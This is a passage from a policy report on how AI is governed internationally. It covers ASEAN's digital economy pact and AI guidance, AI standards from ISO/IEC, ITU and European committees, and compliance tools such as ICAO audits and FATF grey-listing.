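To accommodate differences between members, the agreement lets countries that are ready start specific projects, such as allowing data to flow across borders in one industry, and lets others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said this meant ASEAN would not have to move at the pace of its slowest member. The agreement also allows exceptions for privacy, business confidentiality and national security, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact*.

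The AI provisions may constrain governments much less than the word "binding" implies, because a legal duty to cooperate on AI can still leave each government free to decide what to do. Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade official, said that AI agreements among ASEAN members usually fall under economic and technical cooperation, which includes retraining workers. Members would negotiate specific programmes only after DEFA took effect, according to SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026).

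CNA reports that DEFA also protects source code. Such clauses in trade agreements typically stop governments from requiring foreign companies to disclose their code in order to sell a product, with exceptions for regulators. The wording of any exceptions in DEFA could matter more for AI safety than its provisions on AI cooperation, because an inspector investigating a dangerous system might need to see its code.

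Under the ASEAN Charter, disputes over economic agreements go to a dedicated procedure unless the agreement provides another. ASEAN has had this procedure, modelled on the WTO's, since 2004, but no member took a case to a panel in its first two decades. Governments have preferred to settle their differences privately.

| Text | Legal force | Budget | Secretariat | Compliance clause | State in late 2026 |
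|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI guides of 2024 and 2025 | Voluntary | None of their own | None; a working group coordinates | None | Available as guidance |
| AI Safety Network | Voluntary and non-binding | Left to ministers to arrange | Planned for Kuala Lumpur | None | Still awaiting formal establishment in July, with a promise to complete it by the end of the year |
| DEFA | Binding once in force | Programmes still to be negotiated | Existing economic bodies | ASEAN's economic dispute procedure, unless DEFA sets its own | Signed; due to take effect in May 2027 |

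Expected gains helped DEFA, as they had helped the product agreements. A study that ASEAN's members commissioned in 2023 estimated that the region's digital economy would reach almost $1 trillion by 2030 on its existing path, and up to $2 trillion with the agreement. Those figures now look optimistic. The Straits Times cites a newer report by Google, Temasek and Bain & Company that puts the digital economy at $368 billion in 2026 and projects that it will pass $1 trillion only by 2035. The two studies may measure different things, but DEFA will still have had less than four years to produce results by 2030.

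### Uneven capacity

ASEAN members' ability to carry out AI rules varies as much as their wealth. Singapore has an AI safety institute and wrote the framework that the regional guide draws on. Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025. Poorer members have far fewer specialists and less money to test systems or supervise companies.

Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) reports that the ASEAN Foundation found uneven digital maturity and institutional capacity across the region, including gaps in digital skills, cybersecurity and public trust. Even in Vietnam, only about a quarter of students had received formal training, though almost 90% reported using generative AI. These figures describe schools and universities, so they are weak evidence of whether regulators could examine a frontier model.

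A company can follow a common rule only as far as the countries it trades with allow. For example, a Singaporean exporter that issues an electronic shipping document still has to print it if the receiving country recognises only paper. "A digital trade document is only as good as its weakest border," Wang told The Business Times. With AI, a company might launch a risky product first in the country least able to check it.

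### Guidance or law

Chua and colleagues make the best-developed case for a soft approach. Their report is a joint project of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024. They recommend that ASEAN's members harmonise their approaches rather than enforce uniform regulation, and cooperate on training, research and catastrophic risks. They see the region's diversity as both a strength and an obstacle. Much of their evidence comes from six roundtables with more than 30 participants, so it is better evidence of what specialists thought feasible than of what guidance achieves.

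Voluntary guidance has practical advantages in such a group. Governments can adopt it without waiting for their parliaments and revise it when the technology changes. ASEAN produced its supplement on generative AI about a year after the first guide, while DEFA took more than three years from the start of talks to signature. A member with few experts can use a guide written largely in Singapore and adapt it to its own languages and laws. A strict shared law might lead weaker governments to promise things they cannot deliver.

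Supporters of binding rules can argue that the ASEAN guide relies on goodwill. A company that ignores it breaks no regional rule, and a government that ignores it doesn't have to explain itself to its neighbours. Fraud and disinformation cross borders, so one country's weak safeguards can harm people in another. Kao himself warned that the longer AI develops "without universal rules", the harder it will be to steer towards safety. Analysts quoted in *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet China Daily, said the real measure of DEFA's success would be whether members could respond to the risks of technologies such as AI.

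The two sides are partly addressing different problems. If governments fail to make AI safer because they lack trained staff, guidance and shared research should help, and a stricter treaty would not supply the staff. If a government is protecting a profitable company or wants to attract developers with loose rules, more training will not change its policy. ASEAN's record offers only limited support for binding law in that second case, since the haze agreement was binding and Indonesia stayed out of it for twelve years.

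A regional law would also have limited reach over frontier models, because companies outside Southeast Asia develop nearly all of them. Members could set conditions for selling or using those models at home, and a shared market of more than 660 million people would give companies some incentive to comply. But members could not inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing without the cooperation of the US or Chinese government.

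The ASEAN Minus X formula, which applies to economic commitments, might allow some members to accept binding AI rules before others, though every member would still have to agree to use it. ASEAN places its digital ministers in its economic pillar, according to the Charter's annex of ministerial bodies, and it treated the AI Safety Network as an economic priority, so a common test for AI products could plausibly count as an economic commitment. Rules on military AI or the deliberate misuse of powerful models would be harder to classify that way.

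Much will depend on which country chairs ASEAN, because the chair rotates every year and each government brings its own priorities. The Philippines prepared a declaration in 2026 on helping small businesses grow with AI. Singapore takes over in 2027 and plans to promote shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Malaysia is still pressing for safeguards, and in November 2026 it called for ASEAN and China to work together on governance frameworks for emerging AI risks (The Star, 2026, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*). However, it will not hold the chair again for about a decade.

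## What AI standards have the existing committees agreed?

Committees at ISO and IEC, at ITU and in Europe have been writing texts on AI that are more detailed than the general advice for companies in ASEAN's guides. Most of these texts define terms, explain how to test or document a system, or set out how a company should organise its work. None of the main published texts sets a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must withhold a model.

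### The ISO and IEC committee

ISO and IEC set up SC 42, their joint subcommittee on AI, in 2017. The American standards institute, ANSI, runs its secretariat, and its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei when he took the post. In 2025, about 40 countries, including the United States and China, were participating members, and roughly 25 more were observers. By mid-2025, the committee had published more than 30 documents and was preparing about as many more.

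Some of these documents solve pure coordination problems. ISO/IEC 22989, for example, defines the basic vocabulary of AI. Others deal with data quality, bias and the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems, and ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, come closest to a company's safety policy.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. A company that wants to meet it first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. Senior managers then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks, choose measures to deal with them, and compare those measures with an annex of 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and information for users. The company can leave out a control if it gives a reason. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, keep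 records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It can then hire an outside certifier to check that it meets the standard, normally with a follow-up visit every year.

Clause 6.1.1 of the standard requires a company to set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but lets the company choose them. Suppose two developers find that their models could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. One has decided that this risk is unacceptable and withholds its model, while the other has decided that the risk is acceptable if it monitors users, and releases its model. Both could be certified, provided each had followed its own procedure and the law where it operates.

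Anthropic, one of the main developers of frontier models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a 42001 certificate. The certificate covers the company's management system and sets no limit on any model. It would still help an inspector investigating an accident, who would find named managers, recorded decisions and an earlier risk assessment to compare with what happened. A later standard could build on these procedures by adding limits that every developer had to respect.

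ISO/IEC 23894, also published in 2023, is less demanding. It consists of recommendations, so a company cannot be certified against it. It applies ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI, and covers how to identify risks, estimate their likelihood and consequences, decide which to treat, and review the results. As with 42001, the company decides how much risk to accept.

SC 42 has not published a standard on the safety of frontier models. Its closest work is ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems. In 2025 the committee was preparing parts on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and on testing systems that generate text. These could give laboratories common test methods, though a test method does not determine which results should stop a release. Under ISO's time limits, a formal project that began in 2026 might not produce a full standard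 until 2029 or later.

### ITU's work on AI

ITU has produced far more texts. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which its Secretary-General sent to the ITU Council in March, counts over 470 AI standards and related publications. That total includes unfinished work, and such counts vary widely depending on what people include. A database that ITU shares with ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE lists over 800 texts. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, some of them non-technical. They argue that the growing number of rules and standards has left companies unsure which to follow. Google's philanthropic arm funded their report, and Google would gain from simpler rules because it sells in many countries, but with this many standards, there is probably a good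 deal of overlap.

Most of ITU's texts concern the use of AI in telecommunications and related fields. One study group deals with AI in future networks, and another has written a standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems. The multimedia group has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations and developed an image compression method with ISO and IEC. The security group's work is the closest to AI safety. It is working on threats to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and on ways to verify the agents' identity.

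In March 2025 ITU also adopted Recommendation F.748.44, a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models on which developers build many different products. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that supporters call it the first international standard of its kind and are turning it into a testing system. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads that effort. A common benchmark would let laboratories compare models, but governments would still have to agree on what score makes a model safe enough to release.

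ITU officials present standards as a substitute for binding rules, which they do not expect governments to agree on. According to Stokel-Walker, the deputy director of ITU's standardisation bureau called standards the most practical starting point for cooperation on AI governance, and ITU's deputy secretary-general said that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Philippe Metzger, who heads IEC, said that consensus had become "much more difficult" to reach in a more fragmented world. That is a reason to be less optimistic about standards than the deputy director, because ITU and IEC also rely on consensus for most of their standards.

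### The Doha conference

The ITU's members set its overall direction at a plenipotentiary conference every four years. Only governments vote there. Companies, universities and civil society groups attend as observers, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, was one of the observers.

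The conference adopted its first resolution on AI in Bucharest in 2022. European governments had offered one draft, *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), through CEPT, the regional grouping of European postal and telecommunications authorities. The draft's full title also mentioned the UN's development goals. ITU's *Consolidated proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) went through six revisions between 1 and 6 October, which suggests that even a text about telecommunications took some work to agree. The final text was Resolution 214, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). Its title omits the development goals, but its opening paragraphs refer to them.

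Governments then proposed to widen ITU's work in different directions. One draft resolution, *New Res (AI)*, came from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional group of governments. It would have had ITU's standardisation arm work on the safety and trustworthiness of AI, though only in telecommunications and related technologies. The lead contact was Chinese, with assistance from India, Malaysia and Iran.

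To address the needs of developing countries, Egypt proposed a resolution at ITU's 2025 development conference that directs ITU's development arm to provide technical assistance and training. Members adopted it by consensus after Egypt answered concerns from regional groups and individual countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* (2025). The site calls the resolution a "binding recommendation", but it directs ITU's own work and does not bind governments in how they regulate AI.

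Before the ITU conference in Doha in November 2026, European governments wanted to keep ITU's role limited. The Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) supported ITU work on AI "within its mandate" and without duplicating other organisations. It mentioned cooperation with other UN agencies on AI's benefits for sustainable development, but not safety standards for models. The EU also wanted no nominal growth in the unit ITU uses to calculate members' contributions, while ITU's secretariat was asking for more money for its AI activities.

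European governments were slow to agree on the details. *European Preparations for PP-26* (Mattsson and von der Emden, 2026) lists only three agreed European proposals at the end of April, all for leaving existing resolutions unchanged. The governments were still discussing AI. The Internet Society wanted ITU to keep its AI studies within its technical remit and coordinate them with work elsewhere.

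The conference opened on 9 November. The opening announcement, carried by Business News This Week (2026), mentioned rapid advances in AI but did not list AI as one of the five main issues for delegates. It presented emerging technologies as a means to development. Three weeks later, representatives of 179 of ITU's 194 member states ended the conference with a consensus on AI and several other subjects.

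According to ITU's summary of the outcome, published by the South African technology site IT-Online, members agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI. They also agreed to support international standards and best practices that would make communications technology more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build skills. Countries that disagree deeply about frontier models can accept these commitments because the summary mentions no limit on what a model may do and no duty to test one before release.

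It is harder to establish what governments gave up to reach that consensus. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, to authorised users. Outsiders therefore cannot yet compare the adopted AI resolution with the earlier drafts or tell whether any government had wording removed. ITU normally publishes its Final Acts later, along with members' declarations and reservations, which may reveal some of the dissent.

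The best-documented dispute was about ITU's role in the internet. Some proposals called for new negotiations on the telecommunications treaty that had split the membership in Dubai in 2012, while others would have ended the review of the treaty. The EU and the Internet Society opposed new treaty talks. According to CircleID, ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how members had settled the dispute.

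In Doha, 158 delegations signed the Final Acts. That was 88% of those attending, compared with 62% of the delegations entitled to sign in Dubai. The other 21 in Doha may have had practical reasons for not signing, such as waiting for authority from their capitals. The comparison is also rough because the Dubai conference was revising a treaty. Most of what governments approved on AI in Doha continued work that ITU was already doing, so the broad support is weak evidence that they could agree on stricter rules.

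### Standards for the EU's AI Act

European committees have a harder task because their texts can affect what companies must do by law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets credit. Many of these duties are broad. For instance, a provider must ensure that people can oversee the system effectively and that it has an appropriate level of accuracy. The standards are supposed to turn these duties into steps that an engineer can follow and an assessor can check.

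In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards by 30 April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. To save time, the Commission made the request about a year before the AI Act was final, but this meant experts had to start drafting while politicians were still changing the law.

The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC had created in 2021, with a secretariat at Danish Standards. As at ISO and IEC, experts draft the texts and national institutes vote on them. Consultants working for the Commission also check whether each draft covers the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to cite the published text in the Official Journal, and without that citation a standard approved by the committee has no legal force.

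Republishing ISO and IEC's texts as European standards would have been quickest but not enough, as researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024). The Act requires standards that address risks to people from a particular product, whereas the existing international texts mostly help an organisation manage its own objectives.

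ISO's guidance defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", whereas the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects many qualified older applicants. If the employer still fills its vacancies and nobody sues, it may see little risk to its objectives. Under the Act, the provider has to deal with the harm to the applicants even if the employer is happy with the tool.

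ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to consider effects on individuals and society, but a company can meet it without reducing those effects to a level the EU would accept. JTC 21 therefore began writing new European standards, though it could still borrow from the international ones.

| Subject | Existing ISO/IEC text | New European draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 23894: guidance on managing an organisation's AI risks | prEN 18228: risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
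| Quality management | 42001: a management system for an organisation's AI activities | prEN 18286: a provider's system for meeting the AI Act |
| Data | 5259 series: data quality for analytics and machine learning | prEN 18284: quality and governance of datasets; prEN 18283: bias |

The Commission's request covered high-risk systems but not the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Act has separate duties for developers of those models, who can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Even if JTC 21 finishes everything on its list, Europe will lack a harmonised standard for frontier model safety.

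### Why the European standards were late

None of the new standards was ready by the April 2025 deadline. The subject was difficult, many experts were doing the work alongside other jobs, and there were disagreements that more staff would not have resolved.

One dispute was over how far Europe should depart from the international texts. A company that sells worldwide would like to use one management system everywhere, and may already have paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but regulators needed texts that matched the EU AI Act. This was a distributional conflict over which side would have to adjust.

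Members also had to decide how specific the requirements should be. A precise standard might set a minimum accuracy for recruitment tools, but the right figure depends on the job, the data and which mistakes do the most harm. A flexible standard can set out how a provider should choose a measure of accuracy and justify the result. Members can agree on a flexible standard more easily, but it leaves the provider with much of the discretion that the law was meant to limit.

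Some lawyers thought engineers should not be making such choices at all. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards, although the bodies writing them had little experience of fundamental rights. Legislators still set the duties, the Commission can refuse to cite a weak text, and companies may comply with the Act in other ways. But a small company without its own lawyers will probably find it safest to follow the standard.

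Another dispute was over who could read the texts. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest justified free access to certain harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. ISO and IEC, which rely partly on income from selling their standards, later sued the Commission over public access to texts containing their material. This gave European committees another reason to be wary of building on ISO and IEC's work.

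Under EU law, a company that breaks its duties for a high-risk AI system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and following a harmonised standard is the easiest way to show that it has complied. For some biometric systems, a provider that applies harmonised standards in full can also assess its own product instead of paying an outside body. In all of these arguments, the legal consequences gave companies more reason to fight over a sentence in a European draft than over the same sentence in voluntary guidance. Simcoe's study of the IETF found a similar pattern, though it cannot show how much of JTC 21's delay came from this.

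In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. They assigned a small group of experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed standards that passed the enquiry vote to be published without the usual final vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

These measures left fewer points at which disagreement could delay a text, but they also made the process less open. A small drafting group cannot include every interest, and national institutes lose the chance to vote against changes made after the enquiry. The Commission could also avoid delay by writing "common specifications" itself, which the Act allows if acceptable standards do not arrive. These would have legal force without the committee's agreement, but the Commission would need technical staff to write them and would have to answer for the result.

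The EU then adopted a law in 2026 that postponed the duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed letting the dates depend partly on whether standards and other support were ready, but the law fixed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied.

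Fixed dates give companies less reason to delay the standards. If the duties had started only once the standards were ready, every delay in the committee would have helped companies that wanted to postpone the duties. With fixed dates, a delay could leave those companies having to comply without a standard to follow. However, the EU has already moved the dates once, and companies may expect it to do so again.

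At the end of 2025, the finished texts were mainly ISO and IEC documents that CEN and CENELEC had republished in Europe, including 22989 on terminology and 23894 on risk. Republishing them did not create a presumption of compliance. The most advanced of the new texts was prEN 18286 on quality management, which had gone to public enquiry that October. The Commission had not yet cited any of these texts in the Official Journal.

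### Who writes the texts

Critics say large companies have too much influence over standard-setting. *Bias Baked In* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21. About 55% worked for companies or consultancies and about 9% represented civil society. Almost a quarter of the company representatives came from American firms, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

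Those figures show who took part more clearly than whose views prevailed. They may be incomplete, because the committee does not publish a full list of its experts. "Companies or consultancies" also covers businesses with opposed interests, such as a cloud provider that wants light rules and a testing firm that would earn money from strict ones. A series of drafts in which company experts had removed or weakened requirements would be better evidence of capture (control of the rules by the firms they are meant to restrain), but few outsiders can see the drafts.

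The standards bodies' main defence is that companies only advise. The national institutes cast the votes, and they are supposed to consult a range of interests in their own countries. Organisations representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses can comment on drafts at European level, and the EU pays part of their costs. Companies also know how their systems work, so a committee without them might write requirements that nobody could apply.

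This defence is stronger for the final vote than for the drafting, because a working group's experts have usually settled a text's structure and most of its wording by the time national institutes vote. Microsoft can afford to attend dozens of meetings a year far more easily than a consumer group with two or three staff. Paying independent experts' costs would probably improve balance more than giving them another chance to comment at the end.

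The EU has been more concerned about foreign influence. ETSI, the third European standards body, lets companies vote directly. A 2022 law requires that only national institutes make the main decisions on requests ETSI receives from the Commission. The Commission then sent its AI request only to CEN and CENELEC. This limited foreign companies' formal power, but their European subsidiaries can still supply experts through the national institutes.

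At ITU, the complaint is about China's influence. Stokel-Walker found Chinese companies and institutions prominent throughout the standards programme at ITU's AI summit in July 2026. ITU's new group on embodied AI, such as robots, has Chinese leaders and will next meet in Hangzhou. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs ITU's security study group, complained that Western executives no longer knew what ITU was, while their Chinese counterparts had "organized themselves".

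China's prominence partly reflects Western choices. European governments want ITU to do less on AI, and some American companies prefer to work through ISO, IEC or industry groups, so fewer Western experts are at ITU to challenge Chinese drafts. Some Western participants remain, however. The French government and the French company Thales joined Huawei, China Mobile and the South Korean government in backing ITU's new work on verifying the identity of AI agents.

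## How do international bodies get members to comply?

ISO, IEC and ITU publish AI standards but mostly leave companies and national governments to apply them. International bodies in aviation, finance and trade put more pressure on governments that fall short, though few can impose a penalty themselves. For example, ICAO's auditors cannot ground an unsafe airline, but the United States and the EU can refuse to let it land.

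### Aviation audits and airline bans

Once ICAO's Council has adopted a standard, Article 38 of the Chicago Convention lets a government opt out by notifying ICAO of how its own rules differ. But Article 33 obliges governments to recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. A government that falls below those standards therefore cannot insist that others admit its aircraft.

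Many governments struggle even to report where their rules or practices differ from ICAO standards. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that just over 60% of audited states had an effective system for reporting these differences. About 80% had difficulty publishing the significant ones in the official guides that foreign pilots rely on.

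ICAO has audited its members since 1999. The auditors work through a list of questions, 790 in the 2020 edition, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. They then calculate a score:

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 700 applicable questions and 490 satisfactory answers would score 70%. The score measures how well a government can supervise aviation, so a country with a low score may still have a safe airline. Every question counts equally, so a missing procedure can lower the score as much as a shortage of inspectors. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety. Anyone can compare a state's results with the global average on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* website.

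Average scores for 159 states rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, but the gains were uneven.

| Part of the oversight system | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Aviation authority and its funding | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
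| Continuing inspection | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The first five rows, which cover laws, institutions and staff, improved by almost 10 points on average, while the last three, which cover what inspectors do with them, improved by less than 4. Governments apparently find it easier to pass a regulation or write a training plan than to make an airline fix a fault. The gap between regions is also widest there. In 2024, western and central African states averaged 36% on resolving safety problems, about half the score in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region.

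When ICAO audited states again between 2014 and 2024, 50 results improved, by an average of 21 points, and 39 got worse, by an average of 15. ICAO sees a positive effect in these figures, and the average result improved by about 5 points. But more than two in five results got worse, so a good audit does not guarantee that a government will keep up its standards. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives an average score of 69% for 2025, barely higher than the year before.

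Individual countries can improve much faster. Nigeria's score rose from 70.1% in 2023 to 91.5% after a visit in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The visit was a validation mission, in which experts check whether a government has corrected faults that earlier auditors found. These missions focus on faults the government says it has fixed, so they are likely to raise its score.

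The audits are slow. ICAO's *Insight* (2026) reports that the programme carried out 20 activities in 2025 and postponed seven. It identified 2,862 faults and closed 985. At 20 activities a year, ICAO would need almost a decade to reach each of its 193 members once, and some activities are only partial checks or repeat visits. The programme's current head has suggested exploring time limits for old results. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited six members, including Somalia and Yemen.

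ICAO does not penalise countries for low scores. The commercial pressure comes from governments that control access to large markets and judge for themselves whether other countries meet ICAO's standards. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, began to assess whether other countries' aviation authorities met those standards. It publishes the results, placing countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 1 country can serve the United States and enter code-share agreements with American airlines without limitation, according to the FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024). A downgrade limits that access. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that when the FAA moved Costa Rica to Category 2 in 2019, the country's airlines could continue their existing US services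 but not start new ones.

The EU goes further and bans airlines. If a country's aviation authority cannot meet its international obligations, the EU can ban every airline the country certifies, including those that do not fly to Europe, according to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*. Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports that the latest update followed the unanimous opinion of safety experts from EU member states. The EU therefore also uses consensus, but the country under review has no say in it.

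In June 2026 the EU's list contained 154 banned airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Of these, 126 came from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, 22 came from Russia, and six were individual airlines from elsewhere. AviTrader (2024) counted 129 in December 2024, and Passport News' *Partially Closed Skies* (2026) gives 169 for mid-2025. The totals are a poor measure of global safety because a single decision about a country with many small airlines can change them sharply.

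The EU put all of Kyrgyzstan's airlines on its first air safety ban list in 2006 and removed them in June 2026, citing the country's progress in safety oversight, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). As part of its campaign to end the ban, the Kyrgyz authority had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, which left seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). Having fewer airlines makes supervision easier for a small authority.

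Twenty years is a long time for an incentive to work. Kyrgyz airlines could still fly to Russia and other nearby markets, so the ban probably cost them less than it would have cost airlines that depended on Europe. Mexico, whose airlines rely heavily on American routes, regained its Category 1 safety rating in September 2023, 28 months after the FAA downgraded it. Mexico also had more money and expertise than Kyrgyzstan, so the value of the market explains only part of the difference.

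It is harder to show that the audits have made flying safer. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with a projection based on earlier accident rates and the growth in traffic, and the actual number is far lower. It acknowledges that better technology and other safety measures contributed to the difference. Aircraft would probably have become safer without the audits, and the comparison cannot separate the audits' effect from that of the other changes.

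### Money-laundering reviews and lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies. FATF reviews countries in turn and makes decisions by consensus.

1. Experts from other governments compare the country's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations. They also judge how well the system works in practice, for example whether prosecutors convict money launderers.
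2. FATF's members, or those of the regional body, discuss the report and adopt it. A country with poor enough grades normally gets a year to improve.
3. If it has not done enough by then, FATF can put it on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. Its government commits to an action plan with deadlines.
4. FATF removes the country after a visit confirms that it has carried out the plan. A government that does not cooperate may go on the "black list", and FATF then calls on other countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures.

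After FATF's October 2025 meeting, the grey list had 20 jurisdictions and the black list had three: Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. A fifth round of reviews began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. It puts more weight on results in practice, which governments may find harder to achieve than new laws, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026).

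Grey-listing by FATF works mainly through banks, which face fines at home if they handle criminal money. Customers from a listed country require more checks, and some banks find it cheaper to drop them than to investigate each one. Investors may also use the list as a quick guide to risk. A government can therefore lose foreign money even though grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions on transactions and FATF has not told anyone to withdraw.

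The best-known estimate of that loss comes from the International Monetary Fund. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP when a country joined the grey list. In a country that produces $100 billion a year, that would mean about $1.9 billion less in a quarter.

Kida and Paetzold began with data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Missing data reduced the main sample to 81, of which 28 had been on the list. Their main difficulty was that many other things affect capital flows, including American interest rates, growth forecasts and a country's credit rating. Counting combinations and variations of these, they had 2,842 possible control variables, too many for an ordinary regression.

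Kida and Paetzold used double-selection lasso, a machine learning method. It first selected the variables that best predicted capital inflows, then those that best predicted whether a country would be listed. They then estimated the effect of listing with an ordinary regression that controlled for both sets. The second selection reduces the risk of distorting the result by leaving out a variable that predicts listing strongly but inflows only moderately.

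The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 10.5% of GDP, and only 0.7% of the observations came from periods around a listing. The result also depends on the length of the window around the announcement. It is 4.8% with one quarter on either side and 8.2% with four. Separate estimates for direct investment, securities and other flows add up to 9.5%, which is more than the total.

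A more basic doubt is that some of the money might have left even without the listing. FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions also put investors off. Controlling for credit ratings and other variables reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Earlier studies had found smaller or inconsistent effects. One that Kida and Paetzold cited used records of payments between banks and found 7–10% fewer payments to listed countries, but no consistent change in payments from them.

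Lagarda and Verastegui put the fall in inflows at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, at most about a third of the IMF estimate. They used similar machine learning methods and also looked for a sudden drop at publication, which they put at 1.2–1.4 percentage points. Some of the gap between the two studies exists because they asked a narrower question, trying to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the review. Their estimate is still the safer guide to the effect of the list itself, but it implies a loss of at least $325 million a quarter for the $100 billion economy, which is large enough for a finance minister to notice.

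Some of the damage also lasts after a country leaves the list. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered by only 40–70%, perhaps because banks had closed relationships that were expensive to rebuild. This gives countries not yet on the list more reason to fear it, but it also penalises countries that have already done what FATF asked.

None of this shows that the lists reduce money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui say they did not measure that effect. They also cite research arguing that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance. A government under pressure may quickly pass the laws in its action plan but do much less to enforce them, as ICAO's audits also suggest.

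### Russia's suspension

FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia can no longer attend FATF meetings, but it must still apply the standards and remains a member of FATF's regional body for Eurasia. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia as well, without success.

FATF's ordinary criteria gave it little basis for blacklisting Russia. Its 2019 review had judged Russia's controls on money laundering fairly favourably, and Russia had no action plan that it could have refused to follow. Supporters of blacklisting pointed instead to Russia's military ties with Iran and North Korea and its efforts to evade sanctions. These are serious concerns, but listing Russia on those grounds would have made it easier for other governments to dismiss the lists as political.

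The need for consensus was the other obstacle to listing Russia. China, India and several other members reportedly opposed it. When Pakistan's listing was considered in 2018, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey reportedly objected at first, but Turkey could not block it alone once the other two had dropped their objections. Russia's supporters had more influence and continued to object. Many of them trade heavily with Russia, and a call for countermeasures would have put their banks in a difficult position.

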